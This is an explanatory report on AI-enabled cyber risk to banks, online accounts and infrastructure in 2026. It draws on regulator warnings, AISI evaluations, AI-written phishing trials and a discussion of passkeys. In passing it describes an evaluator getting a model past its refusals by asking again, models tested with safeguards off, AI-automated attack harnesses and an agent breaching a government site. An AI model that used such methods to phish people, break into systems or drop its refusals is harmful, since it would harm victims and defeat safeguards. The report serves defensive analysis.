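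As of 5 December 2026, the Indian warning was the strongest public evidence that AI had helped someone take money from banks. It isn't enough to confirm a theft in which AI did a substantial part of the work, because an unauthorised payment may still be stopped or recalled, and "AI-assisted" could describe any level of AI involvement. No AI-led attack was publicly known to have shut down a bank's services by that date.

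### What financial authorities know for themselves

Financial authorities issued a series of warnings during 2026. In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, said that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in hacking, at greater speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) said the models had structurally increased risk to the whole EU financial system and that there was not yet a fully effective way to reduce it.

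The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), was more careful in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. He added that the best models struggled to stay hidden, cost a lot to use at scale, and were available only to trusted partners. He did not expect these limits to last.

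Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for risks to global markets. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, he warned that frontier AI could "undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a paper, *When machines attack*, in September. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand cited it in November, when it also warned that banks had less time to fix flaws (News Wire, 2026, *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks*).

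*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), an earlier BIS publication, has the most figures. It counts newly published flaws and estimates the cost of an attack. The table separates the authorities' own findings from what they took from others.

| Authority | Its own evidence | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | A survey of financial firms, and confidential information from supervising them | AISI's tests, and Anthropic's count of possible flaws |
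| ESRB | Hypothetical scenarios | AISI's results on The Last Ones, and reports of what the models can do |
| BIS staff (Aldasoro and colleagues) | Calculations of critical flaws per day, and of how security companies' shares reacted to Mythos Preview | AISI's tests, and a telecoms company's count of data breaches |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Incident reports from payment and settlement systems, and a stress test | The BIS paper *When machines attack* |

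Much of the evidence about what models can do comes from AISI. UK Finance (2026), the British banking industry's trade body, also cites AISI's testing in its summary of the Bank of England's July findings. The warnings are therefore less independent than their number suggests. Bailey used almost the same words about "speed, scale and economics" in his July letter for the Bank and his August letter for the FSB. AISI's tests are good evidence, but citing them five times doesn't make that evidence stronger. None of the tests involved a bank.

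The authorities' own figures mostly cover software flaws and firms' expectations rather than attacks on banks. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of critical flaws published per day, across all kinds of software, rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They cautioned that such counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), 88 per cent of the firms that responded to the Bank's survey with the FCA expected frontier AI's hacking ability to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The firms may have formed those expectations by reading the same AISI results.

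The cost estimates soon went out of date. Aldasoro and colleagues put the price of a full attack of 100 million tokens at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. These are prices per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. But by November, GPT-6.2 Astra was getting through the harder Zero Energy network for a median of $168. Criminals were also using cheap open models by then, so two of the limits in Bailey's July letter, cost and access, had weakened.

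*When machines attack* says the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk "from weeks to minutes". The ESRB wrote of it shrinking from weeks to hours. Both may be true of some flaws, but not of the typical one, since attackers never exploit most flaws. The BIS paper also cites a figure from CrowdStrike, a security company, that AI-enabled attacks rose 89 per cent in 2025. Like the NCSC's marked rise, that increase could include attackers who added AI to what they were already doing.

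The evidence about actual incidents is more reassuring. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand said that recent incidents at the systems that move money between banks "remained within expected levels" and had not worried its supervisors. New Zealand is a small country, and the finding covers only what those systems reported, but it comes from the authority's own records. The Bank of England probably has better information from the firms it supervises. Bailey wrote that the Bank could not publish details about individual firms, so outsiders must trust its overall assessment, much as they do with AI developers.

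### One flaw, many banks

The authorities' strongest argument is that an attacker who finds one serious flaw in technology that banks share could disrupt many of them at once, even if no model can rob a bank. Banks buy the same software, rent computers from the same few cloud companies, and build on the same open-source components.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 2 per cent chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If every outage would come from a single supplier that all ten share, the chance is 2 per cent. The average is 0.2 outages a year in both cases, so a regulator who examined one bank at a time would see no difference. Customers would notice one, because they can pay with another bank's card when one bank's cards stop working, but not when every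 bank's cards have stopped.

AI could make this worse by finding flaws in shared components faster and by attacking many banks at once, before the first victim has warned the rest. Aldasoro and colleagues add that each bank is likely to search for flaws in shared software less than would be best for all of them, because it pays the whole cost of its search but gets only part of the benefit.

In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, showing how far a problem at one supplier can spread even without an attacker. The ESRB cites an estimate that the outage cost the largest American companies alone more than $5 billion. Bailey fears more such accidents if banks and their suppliers have to install many more fixes in a hurry.

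There are good reasons to doubt that one flaw would bring down a whole banking system. Banks run different versions of the same product and set them up differently, so an exploit that works at one bank may fail at another. The faulty component may also sit where an attacker cannot reach it. A shared supplier can protect all its customers with one fix, and a large cloud company probably has better security staff than a small bank could hire. The financial system also has some capacity to absorb shocks. New Zealand and Australian regulators tested the four largest New Zealand banks against a severe recession that included a cyber event, and found that the banks could keep lending. However, the test measured whether the banks had enough capital to absorb losses, and a bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to process payments.

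Regulators have begun to prepare for the problem. The British financial sector simulated the loss of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with disruption. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a significant increase in cyber risk from frontier AI, and the November edition added that better agents and open-weight models were making the threat more prominent.

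Such exercises start after an attack has succeeded and test how well everyone recovers, so they cannot show how likely an attack is to succeed. CBEST, the Bank's scheme in which skilled testers attack financial firms with the firms' agreement, could show this. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating the scheme to reflect what attackers can now do. If some of the testers used frontier models, the Bank could publish, without naming any bank, how often they reached a payment system and how often a test payment got past the controls. This would provide the direct evidence about banks that is now missing.

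## What the evidence shows about online accounts

A thief who cannot get a payment past a bank's controls can try to log in as a customer. This is called account takeover, and it also affects email, shopping, payroll and social media accounts. Trials show that AI can write messages people click on, and do so very cheaply. There is much less evidence about how many accounts people have lost as a result.

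### How attackers get in

Many people use the same password on several sites, so criminals who steal one company's passwords try them elsewhere. Simple programs have done this for years. A frontier model could pick out the valuable logins, but it can't make a stolen password work on a site where the owner chose a different one. Stolen logins are already plentiful. For example, the US Justice Department seized a web domain whose server held thousands of victims' bank logins, used in a fraud with losses of about $14.6 million.

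Attackers use deceptive messages to persuade an account's owner to hand over the password. In a typical case from the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), the owner gets a warning about a suspicious payment, with a link to a copy of the bank's website. A model can write the warning in any language, add personal details and answer the owner's questions. It can also copy the website, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites research in which models made fake pages that looked just like the real ones. But the attack fails if the owner ignores the message or phones the bank.

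Other attackers steal a login session. After someone logs in, the service gives their browser a token, a piece of data that saves them from logging in again on every page. A thief who copies the token may not need the password. Thieves usually get the token with a malicious program on the owner's device or a fake page that passes the login through to the real service. A model could help write the program, but someone still has to get it onto the device, and the token stops working once the service cancels it.

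Account recovery lets people back in when they forget a password or lose a phone. If it relies on questions about a first school or a pet's name, a model that can quickly search the web for the answers is a real help to an attacker. The model helps much less when the service sends a code to a phone the owner still has, unless the attacker can talk the owner into reading out the code.

Attackers can also pose as an employee to a company's help desk, or as bank support staff to a customer. The FBI describes callers who tell customers that someone has used their details to buy firearms, then transfer the customers to an accomplice posing as a police officer. AI can imitate voices and hold many conversations at once, but it can't easily get past a help desk that hangs up and rings the employee back on a number already on file.

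In most of these attacks the login page works as designed, so a model's skill at finding software flaws is weak evidence of how well it would carry them out. The exceptions are attacks that exploit a flaw exposing many accounts at once, such as one that lets an attacker copy a company's password database.

### Trials of AI-written messages

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), researchers emailed 101 people who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. Among those who got an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, the same for emails that AI wrote after researching each person online, and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*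 (2026), gives the same rates.

The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally skilled, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI tailored each of its emails to one person. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 70 per cent.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger trial on 7,741 staff of a German university, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). For the personalised emails, they used small open models on their own hardware, as a criminal avoiding detection might. The models searched for each person's email address, then wrote a short profile and an email based on it. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each.

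| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0 per cent, because they count clicks as a share of emails sent rather than delivered. They conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. However, the personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. Among people with information online, the click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent across six small groups, and averaged just under 6 per cent. Compared with that average, personalisation made people about 1.8 times as likely to click.

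The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, but the AI was far cheaper. Each AI email cost about 3 cents, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the expert spent about 29 minutes per click. This is volume uplift because a criminal could send thousands of fairly good messages for the price of a few excellent ones. It also doesn't require a frontier model. The largest model used for the personalised emails had 14 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor.

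Better models would probably get more clicks, since ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models in a small side test. The university had also warned its staff to expect fake phishing emails, which probably lowered the click rates. The researchers did arrange for their emails to bypass the spam filter, but this may not have mattered much, because the university's security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test.

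Older people report the largest losses to online fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked a link. The trial included no human-written emails and no younger people for comparison, so it does not show that AI made the messages more dangerous or that older people are easier to fool. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

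Click rates from different trials are hard to compare because the story in the email can matter as much as who or what writes it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, describes one with 7,225 undergraduates. An email with a threat about their course registration got 37.3 per cent of recipients to click, compared with an average of 13.3 per cent across all the emails.

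An attacker can also build trust before asking for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. 46 per cent complied with a request from the AI, and 18 per cent with one from the human. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that AI could be more useful to attackers in long conversations than in single emails.

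University researchers, not AI developers, ran the two main email trials. Heiding and colleagues noted in 2024 that the White House had called for better tests of whether models can carry out phishing. The best-known hacking tests of 2026 still don't measure this. ExploitGym and FrontierCyber score attacks on software, and AISI's Zero Energy network had no users to deceive. A model's results on these tests are therefore a poor guide to whether it could trick someone into revealing a password.

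### From a click to a lost account

Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but nobody took over their accounts. The link led to a page explaining the study. In a real attack, the victim would usually also have to enter a password and often a one-time code. The attacker would then have to log in before the code expired, without the service blocking the attempt.

Suppose 1,000 people receive an email and 10 per cent click. If 30 per cent of those enter a password, half of those also give up a code, and the service stops a third of the resulting logins, the thief gets 10 accounts. A generic email with a 4 per cent click rate would yield four if the later rates stayed the same.

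This assumes that people who click are equally likely to enter a password whichever email they received, which may be wrong. In the German trial, the generic email written by people was about resetting a password, while many of the personalised ones were about things like conferences and research collaborations. Someone may click on a link in a conference invitation but see no reason to log in. If only 10 per cent of the people who clicked on the personalised email entered a password, the thief would get about three accounts, fewer than with the generic email. A real attacker would probably choose a story that gives people a reason to log in, so the trial could understate the danger as well as overstate it.

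Losing an account does not always mean losing money either. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the trial with older volunteers had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. However, a single employee's account may be enough for an attacker to get into a company.

Researchers have good reasons not to follow the attack further, since that could mean collecting real passwords. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cited ethical concerns about even measuring how well such emails work on their targets, and instead asked participants how suspicious various emails looked. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with a message. Such surveys can help explain why a message is convincing, but people may respond differently to a real email when they are busy.

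### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, records about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million. These losses average about $77,000 per complaint and make up less than 2 per cent of all losses reported. By November 2025, the FBI had already counted more than 5,100 complaints for the year, with losses of $262 million. The full-year count of complaints should not be lower, so the FBI probably reclassified some of them. Both counts exclude victims who told only their bank or told no one.

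The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. About 71 per cent of that money went to investment scams. The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime does not include account takeover, so the report does not show how much of the $359.7 million involved AI.

The complaint category closest to online account hacking is phishing and spoofing. Of its 191,561 complaints, 803 (0.4 per cent) mentioned AI. The true share is probably much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. Victims of investment scams attributed $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses to AI, which the FBI takes as a sign that many didn't realise AI was involved. That may be right, but victims would also attribute only a small share of the losses to AI if most of those scams did not use it.

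Criminals sell AI-assisted phishing to one another. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one such service, EvilTokens, increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380 per cent in 2026. Without the starting number, the increase could mean a few extra attacks or many.

### Why passkeys resist copied login pages

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays under the owner's control, usually on a phone or computer, and the service keeps the public key. At login, the service sends the device a random challenge. The owner approves the login with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The service then checks the signature with the public key.

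The browser links each passkey to the web address where the owner created it. If a thief puts a perfect copy of the bank's login page at a different address, the browser will not use the bank's passkey there, even if the copy fools the owner. The owner also has no password or code to read out over the phone. Microsoft (2026) says passkey users "can't be tricked into signing in to a malicious lookalike website".

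One-time codes do not have this protection, because people can type them into the wrong page. The FBI recommends them but warns that they will not help someone who has landed on a fake login page. Passkeys have limits too. Unit 42, a security company's research team, describes how malware on the owner's device could take over an account protected by a passkey that Google syncs between devices.

A more common problem is that the service offers another way in. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* warns about services that let anyone with the password create a new passkey, and about owners who are talked into switching back to a weaker login. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft found attacks that used passkeys as bait and had compromised cloud accounts.

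Account recovery can undo the protection completely, even if the login page itself remains secure. Okta, which sells login systems, describes an attacker who has been active since at least June 2026 and looks for organisations that let employees reset their own passwords using checks that can be phished. The attacker starts a reset and phones the employee at the same time. The attack then depends on persuading the employee, which is where AI could help most.

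Microsoft is closing some of these gaps. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it is making passkeys the default in its login system for organisations, phasing out text-message and voice checks by the end of 2026, and dropping security questions from password resets in March 2027. In *Why passkeys aren't enough, and how to secure MFA reset and recovery*, McCormack (2026) argues that account recovery should be at least as hard to get through as a normal login. McCormack was writing for a company that sells identity checks, but the advice makes sense because an attacker will choose the easier route.

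Under strict recovery rules, people who really have lost their phones may be locked out for days. Lenient rules become riskier as calls get cheaper. If a help desk has a 2 per cent chance of believing an impostor on each call, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An AI agent could keep calling long after a person might have given up. The help desk can counter this by recording failed attempts and freezing recovery for that account after the first few.

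## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. In 2026, defenders had the best models first, and software makers issued fixes at record rates. But a fix protects only the people who install it, so defenders probably gain more from AI where updates arrive automatically, as they do for web browsers and large cloud services. Attackers probably gain more against old equipment and organisations with few technical staff, including many water companies, hospitals and local councils.

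### The case for defenders

A software maker can search its own code for flaws before selling it, with the source code and the people who wrote it at hand, while an attacker often has only the finished program. Once the maker fixes a flaw, any work an attacker put into exploiting it is useless against customers who update. Martin reports that the NCSC's annual review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can define what normal use looks like.

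AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations could join if they met its conditions.

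Some partners gave their own figures. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The false-alarm rate was lower than human testers'. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes were more than ten times the number from a comparable scan with an older Claude model, though Mozilla had improved its methods between the scans.

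OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. Its Blue tier offers OpenAI's main models for defensive work, and its Red tier gives vetted teams specialised hacking models. About 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives priority to groups such as water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and the maintainers of open-source software. A week later, OpenAI offered Blue to every verified government body at half price.

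The $1 billion consists of credits, training and technical support, and OpenAI did not say what the same access would normally cost. The figure measures what OpenAI is offering, so it is little help in estimating how many flaws anyone will fix.

The British government has started searching its own networks too. Martin describes Project DROMOS, which began as a four-week pilot and grew into a search of live government systems. It found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

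The number of fixes is the clearest sign that this searching has had an effect. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so users don't have to install each one separately. The count does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, or how many remain.

The number of flaws left unfixed matters less than whether attackers will find them. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and its maker uses a model to find and fix 16. If attackers' models can find only the same 16, they will find none of the remaining four. But if an attacker's search is independent of the maker's and has the same 80 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker is 99.8 per cent likely to find at least one of the four.

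Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl after other AI tools had searched the code, which is some evidence that searching leaves fewer flaws to find. However, curl is small and very well maintained, and programs that grow quickly will keep acquiring new flaws.

### The case for attackers

David Chismon of the NCSC based his argument on what happens when an automated action goes wrong. If an attacker's exploit fails, the attacker can usually try something else. A defender's mistake affects the live system. Martin gives Chismon's examples of a fix that cuts off the staff's remote connection and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. A board might see little difference between an attack that shuts down its computers and a defensive mistake that does the same.

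Chismon concluded that a person must weigh and answer for each defensive action, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacking agent can try hundreds of actions while a defender waits for permission to take one. The NCSC suggests deciding whether to automate an action based on the reach and possible severity of its effects, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the action is, and whether it can be undone.

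Attackers also benefit from how much work it takes to remove a flaw everywhere once it is found. Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details that would let others judge its figures. By November, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them, partly because many of the reports were recent.

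Users then have to install the fix. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model can help them turn that information into an exploit. The NCSC warned in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. A record number of fixes therefore also gives attackers more information to use against organisations that update slowly.

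According to Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, technology that its supplier no longer supports gets no more fixes, so its owner must replace it or get it back into support (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). If a model finds a new flaw in such a device, only the attacker benefits, unless the owner can block the attack some other way.

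### How each side replies

Supporters of AI defence can answer Chismon that much of the work does not touch a live system. A software maker can search a copy of its code, test a fix on another copy, and send the update to a few customers first. If the update causes trouble, the maker can withdraw it. Failure can also set attackers back, since an agent that attracts attention inside a monitored network may lose its access.

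This is a good answer for software makers but a weaker one for their customers. A hospital may run a mix of old and new systems that nobody has tested together, and may have no spare copy to try the update on. Chismon advised such organisations to begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising intelligence about threats, and to keep improving their security by traditional means.

His September argument and the NCSC's November prediction are compatible, because defenders may have the advantage in the long run but still fall behind attackers while they learn to use it. The annual review said that defenders' advantage "is not a given" and would require investment and disciplined use of AI.

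### How long a system stays exposed

The race between a fix and an exploit is easier to judge with numbers. Count the day on which the software maker publishes a fix as day 0. If a working exploit appears on day 1 and the owner installs the fix on day 14, the system is exposed for 13 days. In general,

days exposed = day the fix is installed − day the exploit is ready

or zero if the owner installs the fix first. The table shows how this invented example changes.

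| Situation | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed to attack from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Day 1 | Day 14 | 13 |
| Slower attackers | Day 7 | Day 14 | 7 |
| Patching within two days | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 |
| Patching within 12 hours | Day 1 | Day 0 | 0 |
| Owner disconnects the system on day 3 | Day 1 | Day 14 | 2 |
| System was never on the internet | Day 1 | Day 14 | 0 |
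| Attackers knew of the flaw 10 days before the fix | Day −10 | Day 14 | 24 |
| Equipment that cannot be updated | Day 1 | Never | No limit until the owner replaces or disconnects it |

When an organisation patches slowly, each further increase in attackers' speed adds less to its exposure. If an exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 7, the organisation is exposed for six more days. If AI then cuts the attackers' time from a day to an hour, that adds less than one day. Nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from the organisation's own delay. For an organisation that patches within 12 hours, the same cut from a day to an hour increases exposure from zero to up to 11 hours.

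If an exposed system has a 5 per cent chance each day of being broken into, the chance of a break-in is about 49 per cent over 13 days and 5 per cent over one. If AI makes attackers twice as active, so that the daily chance is 10 per cent, those figures rise to about 75 and 10 per cent. An organisation that cut its patching time from 14 days to two, and so its exposure from 13 days to one, would therefore reduce its chance of a break-in from about 49 to 10 per cent, even if attackers became twice as active.

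Exposure also depends on the number of fixes. An organisation that needs 50 urgent fixes a year, and is exposed for 13 days each time, has on average 1.8 exploitable flaws open at any moment. If better searching triples the number of fixes to 150, the average rises to 5.3. If each exposure lasts only one day, the average rises from about 0.14 to 0.41. An increase in fixes that makes a fast organisation safer over time can therefore leave a slow one worse off for now.

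Installing every update immediately may spread a faulty one throughout an organisation, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. Taking a system off the internet avoids that risk and helps against flaws that have no fix yet. It does not stop an intruder who is already inside the network, so the owner still has to install the fix.

### Who can use the best models

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get comparable models. Developers try to prolong it with refusal training, filters, monitoring and vetting, but each has gaps. For example, vetting checks the customer who opens an account, but criminals have bought access from illicit resellers. A developer can close a resold account once it notices the misuse, but it can't withdraw access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

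AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from single tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, on which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI put less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them.

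Safeguards barely interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro's limited ability makes its low price less alarming. It did not get as far through the main range as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

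Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the most capable American models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
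| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran its own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

How far open models lag depends on the skill. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged about one step more than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That fits AISI's estimate of the lag. But in April Mythos Preview used 18 of the ExploitBench flaws to run its own code, and three months later Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

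The gap may be smaller for an attacker than it is in the table. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. With ordinary access, where safeguards are on, an attacker might get more help from Kimi K3 even though it is the weaker model.

A developer can also try to leave dangerous skills out of an open model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general skill at programming and persisting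 with long tasks, which Moonshot would not want to remove. Anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model further on attack material.

Harnesses spread in the same way. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, says that the code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting Artex on 8 October. A search of internet scans up to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control pages, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the takedown. Researchers and professional testers run some of these pages, so this is not a count of criminals. But it shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies.

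AISI's estimate fits the NCSC's expectation that open models will catch up with the Astra models at hacking during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027. Catching up will take longer if open models have more trouble with the latest advances, as Kimi K3 did with exploits. Either way, an organisation that needs two years to replace its old equipment cannot safely wait to find out how long the lag is.

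### Power, water, health and government services

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers using AI tools had been targeting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the tools automate everything from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise.

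The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. But Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US agency CISA said the same week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. Together the two statements are good evidence that the attacks are real and widespread. Neither agency is reported to have said that AI had cut off power or water.

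In its annual review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malicious software by 2028. Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until it pays. An attack on a water company's billing office could fulfil that forecast without affecting the water pumps.

Attacks on machinery require more steps. An attacker usually has to get from the office network to the controllers that open valves, run pumps and switch circuits, and then know enough about the physical process to disrupt it. Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial simulation, but no one was defending the simulated systems.

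However, the fixes that protect a browser often do little to protect this equipment, because companies may keep a controller for decades and installing an update can mean stopping the process the controller runs. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that "we all have systems we can't patch", so system design would be important, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. New Zealand's NCSC advises keeping industrial systems, other old systems and administrators' login pages off the internet, and assuming a break-in will happen anyway.

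Small utilities are also short of staff. The Next Web objected to OpenAI's subsidy, arguing that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". If those engineers can deal with five findings a week, a tool that produces 50 will mostly add to their backlog. OpenAI has partly anticipated this with a pilot that combines access with training for public bodies and water systems in more than 40 American states, but these organizations will still need people to do the repairs.

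Hospital staff need records at all hours, so both an attack and a hurried update can harm patients. An attacker may be able to extort a ransom by locking the records, without reaching any medical equipment. Backups and rehearsed paper procedures protect patients whether an attack or an update causes the failure.

A tax office has to keep its public portal on the internet, but it can block internet access to administrators' pages, staff systems and forgotten test sites. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare statistics site got in through a public server, so limiting which other systems such a server can reach matters as much as securing the server itself.

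The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results starts with these exposed systems. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wants organisations to know what they expose, maintain it fast enough, detect suspicious activity on it, and be able to isolate and recover it. The agency suggests moving many systems behind a login service or a private connection. It advises owners who cannot scan, patch or monitor an exposed old system to plan to remove it, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

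The FBI went further than the NCSC in wanting basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials or isolating a system, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. This seems to contradict Chismon, but the NCSC's own criteria can reconcile the two. Cancelling one employee's login affects one person and is easy to undo, so a mistake does little harm. Isolating a hospital's records or a power station's controls could do as much damage as the attacker, so a person should decide.

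### Which measures to take first

The measures below are listed by how much they depend on disputed forecasts about AI, starting with those that make sense whichever forecast is right.

| Measure | What has to be true for it to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1. Take unnecessary systems off the internet, install available fixes, use passkeys, keep tested backups and rehearse for an attack | Attacks continue at about their present level |
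| 2. Replace or isolate equipment that cannot be updated | Attackers go on exploiting old flaws for years |
| 3. Use AI to search code and networks for flaws | Models find flaws that attackers would also find, and staff have time to fix them |
| 4. Patch exposed systems within hours and automate basic containment | Exploits and intrusions often move faster than people can respond |
| 5. Build networks of defensive AI agents | Human teams cannot keep up, and the agents become safe enough to act on live systems |
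| 6. Restrict access to the most capable models, including by withholding their weights | The models' success in tests carries over to real organisations, and restrictions delay attackers for long enough to matter |

The first group of recommendations would have been good advice before frontier models existed, so even someone who shares Newport's doubts about AI companies should support them. Chichester called rehearsal the most useful step an organisation could take. It is also cheap and works whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

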